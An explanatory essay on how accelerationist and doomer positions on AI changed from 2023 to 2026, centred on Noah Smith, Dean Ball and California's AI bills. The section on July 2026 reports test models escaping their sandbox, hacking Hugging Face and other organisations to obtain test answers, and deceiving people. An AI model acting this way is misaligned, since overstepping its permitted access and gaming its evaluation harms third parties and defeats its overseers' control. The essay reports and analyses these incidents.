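# Why some economic-growth advocates and former sceptics now support AI regulation, and how the accelerationist and doomer camps have changed

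## The two camps, and the events of 2023 to 2026 that tested them

Since about 2022, people who argue in public about artificial intelligence (AI) have sorted one another into two camps. Accelerationists think companies should develop AI quickly and under few legal limits, because delay does more harm than good. Doomers think advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity, and many of them want governments to slow or stop its development. "Doomer" is often an insult, but no neutral word as short has replaced it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, an essay hostile to the accelerationists, describes them using "doomer" and "decel" to dismiss anyone who questions them.

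Between 2023 and late 2026, some prominent growth advocates (writers, economists and organisations whose main cause is faster economic and technological progress) came to support some regulation of AI. Other prominent people, who had publicly doubted that AI would become very capable or that it could cause a catastrophe, withdrew part of that doubt. Many people saw the same events and kept their views, while some doomers changed their demands or their allies. Most of the changes were partial, so they are hard to describe without knowing what each camp had originally claimed.

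### What the founding texts claim

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a post of May 2022 by "Beff Jezos", the online name of Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics. Hostility to the safety movement was there early. In a conversation of March 2023, which diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) transcribes, Jezos recalled that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. (EAs are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of them rank AI among the gravest risks.)

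Beff Jezos set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. He starts from thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that life and intelligence result from this tendency. He sees capitalism as the same process on the scale of a civilisation, with firms and states competing and resources flowing to those that prove useful. In his view, regulators cannot steer such a system, because their models of it are too simple and information decays on its way up to them. He also thinks that trying to steer it does damage. He borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness, and concludes that rules which suppress variety slow a civilisation's progress. He therefore argues that markets should be left to find the uses of a new technology.

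The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe favours to what people should want. A reader commenting on the post gave the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the patient's death would return useful nutrients to the soil.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, kept the economics but dropped most of the physics. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues that growth has only three sources (more people, more natural resources and better technology) and that only technology can supply it for ever. He writes "We believe in accelerationism", which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. He holds that people will die if AI is slowed, and he calls the deaths it would have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" first under the heading "The Enemy", where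 he says his enemies are ideas and not bad people. His firm invests in technology companies and so has an interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it. The firm reposted a podcast about the manifesto, by Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), on 1 January 2026.

The worried side produced its own short texts in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Under the proposal, other AI work could continue, including making existing systems safer and more accurate. Meanwhile, experts would draw up shared safety rules, and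 lawmakers would create regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the pause it called for never happened. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives were trapped in a "race to the bottom". His institute's 2025 statement, with some 134,000 signatures, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

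On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no policy, which is presumably why three executives competing to build stronger systems could all sign it. Their signatures also make "doomer" an awkward label, since a loose use of the word would cover the heads of the companies that doomers want to restrain.

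### Four questions under two labels

The labels "accelerationist" and "doomer" each combine answers to four separate questions: how capable AI will become and how soon, how dangerous a given level of capability is, whether governments can regulate AI competently, and what would be lost by delaying it.

The two camps hardly differ on how capable AI could become. Jezos looks forward to a "technocapital singularity", and Andreessen thinks humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff". The signatories of the pause letter ask whether anyone should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Sceptics who expect AI to stay mediocre disagree with all of them. These sceptics often sided with the accelerationists over policy because they saw little point in regulating a danger that would never arrive. Since their position depends on AI staying mediocre, news that the models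 have improved should trouble them far more than it troubles Andreessen, who predicted it.

The camps do disagree about danger, but only partly over facts. Jezos writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, so he can regard machines eventually succeeding humans as a continuation of evolution. No experiment could settle that disagreement. Andreessen does not share this view. In his manifesto, machines work for people, and people remain the masters of technology. The pause letter's signatories fear that people will lose that mastery.

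The two camps cite different precedents for how well governments regulate technology. Andreessen points to nuclear power, where he thinks too much caution kept a clean and abundant source of energy off the market. A footnote in the pause letter lists technologies that societies did hold back, including human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes. These precedents are weak evidence of what a regulator could do about AI, because AI is easier to copy than a nuclear reactor and much more profitable than human cloning.

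How much harm a delay does depends on what is delayed. Andreessen points to the cures and safer cars that would arrive late. The pause letter's signatories argue, in effect, that most of those benefits could come from existing systems, and speak of enjoying "a long AI summer" before anyone builds the next generation. Their argument fails if the important cures need that next generation.

An invented example shows how someone can change one of the four views and keep the others. In 2023 Ruth, an economist, believes that language models will stall well short of an expert scientist, that a model which did match one would be dangerous because it could help somebody build a pathogen, that legislatures write technology law badly, and that delaying a good drug by a year leads to thousands of deaths. By 2026 models are doing work she never expected from them, and she gives up the first belief. She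 keeps the other three, so the danger now seems pressing to her rather than hypothetical, but she still expects legislatures to write the law badly. She might well support a rule that makes companies report accidents while opposing a licensing agency. A headline saying that another sceptic had joined the doomers would misrepresent her position.

### The policies in dispute

Much of the argument since 2025 concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, stronger AI systems, with less and less human work. The fear is that if each generation builds the next one faster than people could, mistakes may compound before anybody has understood them. AI already does some of this work. In research published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code that went into its own codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More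 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Research also involves choosing what to try, so the figure does not by itself mean that AI systems can do all the research needed to build their successors.

A pause stops the development of more capable AI systems for a time. Pacing is a milder policy that lets development continue but limits how fast companies automate AI research. A slow enough pace amounts to a pause, which is one reason opponents tend to treat the two as the same. Either policy, if applied to the whole industry, needs a way to check that rivals at home and abroad are complying, and nobody has built one.

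A transparency law requires much less. AI developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't need a licence or face a ban. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for governments that expect transformative AI before long, includes reporting rules among the steps that build up a regulator's knowledge "without creating significant barriers to innovation". Such a law is therefore the natural first measure for someone like Ruth to support. If the legislature gets it wrong, the harm is mostly extra paperwork. However, a company can publish a poor safety plan and still comply in full.

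In pre-release testing, a government or outside body examines a new model before the public can use it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does this. Its staff have models attack simulated computer networks, with some of the developers' safety filters switched off, to find out what the models could do in the worst case. People who favour testing disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to hold back a model that does badly.

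### July 2026: AI models attack outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability, and had put them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the models had escaped this environment. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the answers. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Another was a stronger research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release.

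Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. On 16 July it announced that an attacker had broken into its systems earlier that week, and that it believed the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test environment*). OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on their own side, but Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by the time they got in touch. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks in the spring to notice that models in a cybersecurity test had begun doing something other than answering the questions. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also got into a small number of accounts on other online services, but that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

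Other developers then checked their own records. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Two of the three victims had not noticed. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do the same, and within a week Meta had a case of its own. These incidents were less dramatic than OpenAI's. Meta blamed Irregular, the outside company running its test, for a faulty set-up that had left the model connected to the internet. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular told Reuters that Anthropic's cases had the same cause and that Meta's involved no escape. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Its *Incident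 Report* (2026) describes agents that went far beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and tried to deceive real people, though its staff found no resulting harm.

In every incident, somebody had told the models to solve a hacking problem, usually with safeguards off, and the models pursued it past limits that their operators had assumed would hold. This does not show that the models had ambitions of their own, and AISI's investigators could not establish how far the agents understood that their targets were real. But several well-funded specialist organisations had misjudged what their models would do, and in some cases took months to find out. That is strong evidence about capability and weaker, though not negligible, evidence about danger. It leaves open whether a government would have done any better.

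People interpreted the attack on Hugging Face according to what they already believed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long held that advanced AI cannot be controlled, told Kahn and Forlini that he expected more such attacks. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded instead that safety requires open development, with AI in the hands of every defender. His staff had first tried to fight off the intruder with a leading American model, but its safeguards hindered them, so they ended up using an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

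Both laboratories briefly took steps that resembled a pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Anthropic suspended the riskier part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Each company chose what to suspend and for how long, and could resume when it liked.

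### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that AI could make the future much better, but that this is not guaranteed. They say their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that development will then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argue that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. So they want the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technical means and institutions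 needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Tegmark had given much the same diagnosis in 2023, when he said that competition kept executives from stopping. The signatories propose a far more modest remedy than his. They do not ask any company to slow down now, or call for a pause, a licence or a ban. They name no threshold at which pacing should begin, promise nothing on their employers' behalf and never mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

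akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list from launch day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Staff at Anthropic account for 533 entries, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Mowshowitz put the total at 1,224 the next day, and Willison put it at 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently joined OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

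The signatories are more notable for their prominence than their number. A rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, using staff totals from LinkedIn, put them at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed, been cautious or been too busy to sign.

The letter does not mention the attack on Hugging Face, though Nolan reports that the attack alarmed people inside the laboratories. Anthropic tied its endorsement to its June research on RSI, and the AI researcher David Krueger attributed the signatures to a general unease with many sources. The attack probably prompted some of the signatures, but there is no way to tell how many.

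The signatories wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Carroll's colleague Vie McCoy, addressing accelerationist followers, opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn of extinction from AI, thought the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but far too soft. He objected especially to the phrase "address emerging risks", because a signatory could take it to mean preventing machines from replacing humanity while a reader took it to mean fixing leaky test environments. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the signatures were worth it.

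## Noah Smith: from dismissing the danger of chatbots to fearing engineered viruses

Noah Smith is an economist who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter with more than 400,000 subscribers. He likes new technology and distrusts people who predict disaster, and in early 2023 he thought the fear of language models was a little silly. Three years later he wrote that AI-made viruses were keeping him up at night. He also identified the mistaken premise in his old argument, which makes his change of mind easier to check than most.

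### The 2023 argument

*LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023) appeared a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Smith accepted that an artificial general intelligence, able to do whatever people can do, might one day exist and might even kill everyone. But he denied that language models were such an intelligence, and he doubted that they had brought one closer. He compared them to the gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, where people see the hand and assume there is an arm. In the same way, people who hear good conversation assume it comes from a mind that can also plan and act.

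He then listed ways in which humanity could die quickly, from nuclear war to extermination by robots, and looked for the part a language model might play in each. His reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. A language model produces text, and only when a person asks for it.
2. Text cannot launch a missile or steer a robot, so a model can kill only through people, by persuading them to do something terrible or by teaching them how.
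3. Teaching adds little. The model learned its methods from published material, which a determined reader could find with a search engine.
4. Persuasion adds little either. Cults and despots already talk people into atrocities, and if talk is enough to set off a superweapon, somebody was going to set it off anyway. A rogue model would also probably give itself away first by talking people into something smaller.
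5. So there is no plausible way for language models to end humanity.

He concluded that people should protect weapons and their command systems against human madness and error, and not try to slow AI down.

Readers objected in the comments that hardly anyone held the view he was attacking, and that the people he had in mind were worried about what language models would lead to. Smith's premises describe the chatbots on sale in early 2023 fairly well, but the readers had a point, because his title makes a claim about a whole technology, which engineers could connect to other things. He partly recognised this, writing that engineers might be able to build something with more senses and more independence, but he thought language models were nowhere near it.

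In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was not very afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which he still saw as a more distant danger. He granted that nobody could prove it would be harmless, but argued that a species that refused to invent anything that might kill it would still be hunting and gathering. He expected a superintelligence to live peacefully alongside people. He later summarised his reasoning by saying that an AI able to control the physical world would be clever enough to see that cooperation would serve it better than genocide, just as smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful.

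That analogy is weak. Rich societies are peaceful partly because their members trade with one another and can hurt one another, but a machine that controlled its own mines, factories and robots wouldn't need people to trade with it or refrain from hurting it. Smith also said in the December post that something else about AI did scare him.

### The premise that failed

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith answered readers who had asked why he had become so gloomy. The post dates from about February 2026, since he describes the December post as two months old. He first explained that his rabbit had been ill, so he was in a bad mood when he wrote a recent post about AI taking control of the world from humanity. But he had expected this since he was a boy reading science fiction, and he still hoped it would turn out like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilisation and look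 after the people in it. His view of humanity's distant future had therefore hardly changed, but he had become much more worried about catastrophes that would kill people before then.

Smith gave up the premise that language models can only talk. They can also write and run computer code, carrying out long tasks with nobody supervising each step. He uses "vibe-coding" to mean describing the software you want and having an AI make it. He thought he should have expected this, since code is also a language, and an easier one for a machine to learn because the machine can test whether the code works. He defended the rest of his 2023 argument, and said it would have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs".

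In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Smith said he now expected AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie, and only later into a god. A genie in this sense is powerful and can work alone for a long time, but it has no aims of its own and does what its owner says. He thinks a genie is more dangerous than a god because a god would have little reason to kill anybody, whereas some genie owners will want to kill people.

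Oddly, he therefore finds disobedient AI reassuring. If a system sometimes refuses instructions or strays from its task, a murderer cannot rely on it, and society learns of the danger from small failures before a large one happens. The interview took place some months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By his reasoning, that attack should have been partly good news, because it did limited damage and alarmed many people. However, the models pursued their assigned task with great persistence, which is the quality he fears in a genie.

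### Robots, harvesters and viruses

In the February post, Smith considers three ways AI might destroy civilisation, and he thinks a robot takeover is the least urgent. To do without people, AI would have to run everything it needs to survive, including mines, chip factories, data centres and robot factories. Robots are still too crude for that, and he thought models also needed a longer memory. He expects AI to need human labour for years, which leaves time to prepare, and he expects it to be wise enough to leave people alone by the time it can do without them.

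He worries somewhat more about food. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines in rich countries run on software, and he expects AI to write nearly all of it before long. If AI then sabotaged the software or stopped it working, people would begin to starve within weeks. He takes the idea from E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". The danger grows if people forget how to program. Smith cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which software developers who learned a new tool with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz than those who worked by hand. A quiz taken minutes after a lesson is weak evidence about whether the world will have enough programmers in ten years, but Smith does not rely on it heavily. He ranks the failure of farm software below a pandemic because several companies make powerful AI, so if one company's system went wrong, people could use another's to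 repair the damage. They would lose that option if the systems colluded or the faulty one locked everybody out.

Smith ranks engineered pandemics first among the dangers of AI. In his scenario, a person who wants to destroy humanity gets hold of an AI agent without working safeguards, has it design viruses much worse than any natural one, and has automated laboratories make them. He considers this the top danger because the attacker has to do so little. A virus spreads by itself, whereas a robot army has to defeat people and sabotaged software has to stay broken.

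The pandemic scenario also requires fewer assumptions than the robot scenario, which depends on what goals an AI would have, and nobody knows that. A pandemic would need only an obedient AI and a murderous person, and there have always been murderous people. Smith can therefore keep his belief that a superintelligence would be peaceful and still fear what people could do with the AI they already have. He also gives an economic reason to expect the safeguards to weaken. Human supervision takes time and money, so competing companies and laboratories will remove it wherever they can.

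By August 2026, Smith (2026) had estimated in *Here's how we're all going to die* that AI-enabled bioterrorism had, "off the top of my head", about a 10 per cent chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30 per cent chance of causing destruction on a world-changing scale. He had earlier told Shapira that he first arrived at 10 per cent by questioning several AI models, which began at about 1.5 per cent and which, by his own account, he "badgered" until they reached 10. He also looked at a 2023 survey of forecasters whose answers clustered around zero and around 10 per cent, and decided that it was prudent to act as if the second group was right. Because a figure that a chatbot gives after repeated pressure mostly reflects that pressure, the number is best read as a statement of how worried Smith is.

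### From test scores to a pandemic

Smith's best-known piece of evidence is a test made up of very hard practical questions about what to do when laboratory procedures go wrong. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote it with virologists. Virologists with doctorates correctly answered an average of 22.1 per cent of the questions in their declared specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent. Smith took the figures from a report in Time magazine.

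Those results date from the spring of 2025, and o3 is now an old model. In August 2026, Fist and Khan, two analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for faster scientific and technological progress, wrote that current models "significantly outperform human virologists" on such questions. Models matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting in April 2025, years earlier than forecasters had expected. In a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Smith and Ramez Naam (2026) reproduce in their post of 4 December, *AI biosecurity*, the median expert had predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record at prediction, had predicted 2034.

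The result also weakens the third step of Smith's 2023 argument, which he did not retract. A chatbot can answer a novice's questions, and if it can explain why an experiment has failed better than most specialists can, it is doing more than a search engine does. Smith seems to give himself too much credit when he claims that he would have been right about mere chatbots.

Even so, several more things would have to happen before a good test score led to mass death. Someone would have to turn the advice into successful laboratory work. A virus far worse than the natural ones would have to be possible, and the AI would have to find a design for it. The virus would then have to get past every defence. The test is evidence about the quality of the advice, and a model with a perfect score could still fail at any of the later stages.

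There is a little evidence about how much AI advice helps people. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, trials published in May 2025 found that Claude Opus 4 raised people's performance on relevant tasks about two and a half times, enough for Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards. Such trials come closer to measuring the danger than a written test does, though the tasks still fall well short of producing a finished weapon. In Smith's other scenario, machines run the laboratory, so no unskilled human is involved. His own reasoning makes this less plausible, because he writes that people will no longer be needed in fields where data are plentiful, outputs can be verified and there are no physical bottlenecks. Writing software fits that description, but virology fits it badly, because the only sure way to find out whether a design works is to make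 it and test it, which takes materials, equipment and time. When Smith asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, about his scenario, it also said that AI speeds up the work but does not yet replace experiments. It put the chance of a catastrophic outbreak from one compromised laboratory at "still low, but not negligible".

Claus Wilke, a computational biologist who has designed viruses himself, doubts that such a virus is possible. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes his reply to Smith. Wilke argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between killing and spreading, that nobody has done the basic science needed to overcome it, and that an AI cannot deduce the missing results by reasoning alone. He thinks an attacker might kill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people, as a bomber might without AI, but he is "quite confident" that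 an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades. In his view, Covid was close to the worst that a virus can do, because it was mild enough for many people to ignore while they passed it on.

Smith's best reply to the trade-off was to remind Shapira that the Black Death, and smallpox among Native Americans, were both contagious and extremely deadly. Those epidemics struck people without modern medicine, so they do not settle what would happen now, but they do make it hard to treat Covid as the limit of how dangerous a natural pathogen can be. Smith and Naam add that natural pathogens kill as a side effect of reproducing, whereas a designer could aim to kill. That is a reason to think that some kinds of pathogen have never evolved, but it does not show that such pathogens are feasible.

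The viruses AI has designed so far are much more modest than the one in the scenario. In his August introduction to Fist and Khan's post, Smith wrote that AI can already design "viruses not found in nature", and concluded that his fear was not science fiction. He was right about the viruses, but Scientific American described them that month as more than 90 per cent similar to existing ones. They infect only the bacterium *E. coli*, and the model that designed them was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. However, the researchers took most of these precautions voluntarily, and another group could leave them out.

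It also matters which kind of AI does the designing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* distinguishes language models, which spread existing competence to more people, from specialised biological design tools, which somebody would need in order to create a dangerous new organism. Restricting a few specialised tools might be enough if this distinction held, but it is weakening. Smith and Naam point to a November 2026 paper in which OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins without using any specialised model, and that laboratory tests had confirmed the designs. A working protein is far simpler than a working virus, but general models are clearly beginning to do the work of specialised tools.

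Smith and Naam also argue from the record of experts who underestimated AI. The mathematician Terence Tao said in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and AI solved it within weeks. They admit that biology is not mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, so Tao's error is weak evidence of how fast anyone can get through years of experiments. They argue more convincingly that the threat should be judged by what AI will be able to do by the time a society-wide defence is ready. Building such a defence takes years, and Wilke's confidence about the next few decades is itself a forecast about AI.

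The usual reply to Smith is that AI will produce vaccines as quickly as it produces viruses. He answers that even if an AI designed a vaccine within hours, people would still have to make it, transport it and inject it, and distributing the Covid vaccines took months. The attacker also has a head start, because nobody begins on the vaccine until people are falling ill. Nor can anyone find and repair the weaknesses in a human body before an attack, as companies can with software. This is a strong argument against relying on vaccines alone, but a weaker one against early detection of outbreaks, stockpiled protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which work against viruses that nobody has identified yet. Wilke also recommends several of these measures, so he and Smith disagree much more about how worried people should be than about what governments should build.

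Biologists are divided. Sam Rodriques complained in September that people were badly mistaken about the risk, and that AI's benefits to medicine would be far larger. Kevin Esvelt of MIT answered that scientists should not casually assert that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. Most designs fail, he wrote, but with enough attempts one may succeed. The available evidence supports a real and growing chance of a serious attack. The case for the collapse of civilisation rests only on a chain of possibilities, several of which are untested, including some that it would be wrong to test. Smith's 10 per cent therefore has little basis, but his critics have no good way to show that the figure is near zero.

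### What he wants governments to do

Smith is still enthusiastic about AI. He opened his August introduction with "I love AI technology" before saying that there was a substantial chance it would kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. In a 2026 interview with empiricrafting, *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he presented even modest AI as humanity's gamble against stagnation. He has changed his mind about what current models can do, and so about what malicious people can do with them, but not about the value of progress.

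Smith initially had a low opinion of AI regulation. In his 2024 post *How I would regulate AI*, he thought it fairly likely that rules would slow AI down and still miss the harm it eventually did. He approved of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required safety tests of the largest models, because it was light. He was doubtful about SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers answer for what their models could do before training them. Since nobody could know that, he expected companies to issue worthless assurances of complete safety. He offered his own ideas for reducing catastrophic and economic risks, starting with a rule to reserve some resources for human use, which was meant to keep people from being displaced as horses were. This fits his argument of the same year that people could keep well-paid jobs alongside very capable AI.

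Two years later, in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith asked why there was so little regulation of AI. He was writing in about early March 2026, during a quarrel between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on the military use of the company's models. He disliked the government's methods but thought that no state could let a private company control a superweapon. Yet the public already had AI agents, which he expected to become more dangerous than guns or tanks, with no licences and no monitoring. Governments forbid private citizens to own working tanks but let them own cars, which can also kill a crowd, because the economy depends on them. Smith left open whether an AI agent is more like a tank or a car, and the choice of policy depends largely on the answer. He suspected that governments would act only after somebody had used an agent in a terrible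 attack.

He told Shapira that a 10 per cent risk was high enough to justify "drastic action". Asked which action, he said that the choice between a pause and other policies was "actually beyond me". Although he had come to share much of the doomers' alarm, he liked them no better, and he accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, of having made catastrophe more likely. Smith was much surer about how to campaign than about policy, and argued that officials will not act on a danger unlike anything they have seen, but might act on bioterrorism, which they can imagine.

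When the employees' letter of July 2026 made pacing the main subject of debate, Smith gave the subject space in his newsletter without endorsing pacing. "I haven't waded into the pacing debate myself," he wrote in August, introducing Fist and Khan's case for preparing to limit automated AI research. He said their proposals, which followed in the Institute for Progress' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, "didn't disappoint", but this general praise for a long and varied list does not commit him to any item on it. In September, after Dario Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, Smith (2026) wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that both the remaining sceptics and China needed to be "properly scared".

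In the December post, Smith and Naam go further: they want policy to prevent anyone from creating such weapons, as well as to strengthen defences against them. To prevent it, governments would have to restrict laboratories, materials or the AI models themselves. Rules for laboratories would leave AI development almost untouched, but limits on the models would raise Smith's worry from 2024 that regulators would slow the technology down and still fail to stop the harm.

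## Dean Ball and Samuel Hammond: policy analysts who came to support rules for the most advanced AI

Dean Ball and Samuel Hammond are policy analysts who have both worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that wants faster technological progress. Both are wary of regulators, but by the summer of 2026 both wanted the United States to prepare ways of slowing automated AI research. Ball came to this position after changing his mind about how soon the dangers would arrive, while Hammond had been alarmed since 2023.

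### Ball's case against SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The day after the text appeared, Ball began attacking it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with an article called "California's effort to strangle AI".

*On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes the bill's first version, which defined a model as having a hazardous capability if it made certain harms, such as a biological attack with mass casualties, much easier to cause. Conservatives and libertarians had several objections to the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* complained that developers would have to certify a model's safety before training it, and would be responsible for what other people did with modified copies. It accepted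 that rules on cybersecurity should apply before a large training run. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* objected to "impossibly high" standards and warned that such laws would cause America to lose its lead in AI.

Ball objected mainly to the bill's timing. In *The Timing of AI Regulation* he argued that legislators should wait for clearer evidence that AI models could cause a catastrophe, because they could then write a law to fit the danger. He added that he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence came soon. After Wiener softened the bill that August, Ball wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that it would make sense if models had become dangerous and a rich company such as Meta had ignored good safety practice and released one for anybody to download. The amended bill would then be "among the lightest touch ways" of preventing harm, but he did not think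 this was the current situation.

Ball's opposition depended on a judgement about the facts, and he had said in advance what would change it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. In his veto message, quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed*, Newsom complained that the bill singled out models by size and ignored whether anyone was using them for something risky. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is nearly the opposite of Ball's view.

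Ball's judgement shifted within weeks, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Ball said that after using o1 a little he could see superhuman programming and mathematics coming. He also predicted that AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, and thought it could do so without a new model design. Between o1-preview's release and the interview, he spent five months in the White House as the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By the time of the interview he supported SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which Newsom signed that month.

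### What changed between the two bills

SB 53 overlaps a good deal with the final text of SB 1047, but the bills differ on who decides whether a model is safe enough.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
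| Safety plan | Write one before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it and publish it; also publish a report with each new model |
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No general duty beyond following the company's own plan |
| Liability | The state could sue over violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat violations | Fines of up to $1 million per violation of the act; no new liability for harm that a model does |
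| Shutdown | Be able to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No such duty |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days; to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, including contractors, who report violations or serious risks | Protection for employees whose work is managing catastrophic risks |

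Under SB 1047, a court could have found that a company had taken too little care, regardless of what was in its safety plan. SB 53 lets the company set its own standard, and the state can punish it for lying about that standard or failing to meet it. The bills have similar rules only on publishing plans, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, so Wiblin understated the difference when he suggested that SB 53 "does a little bit less" than SB 1047.

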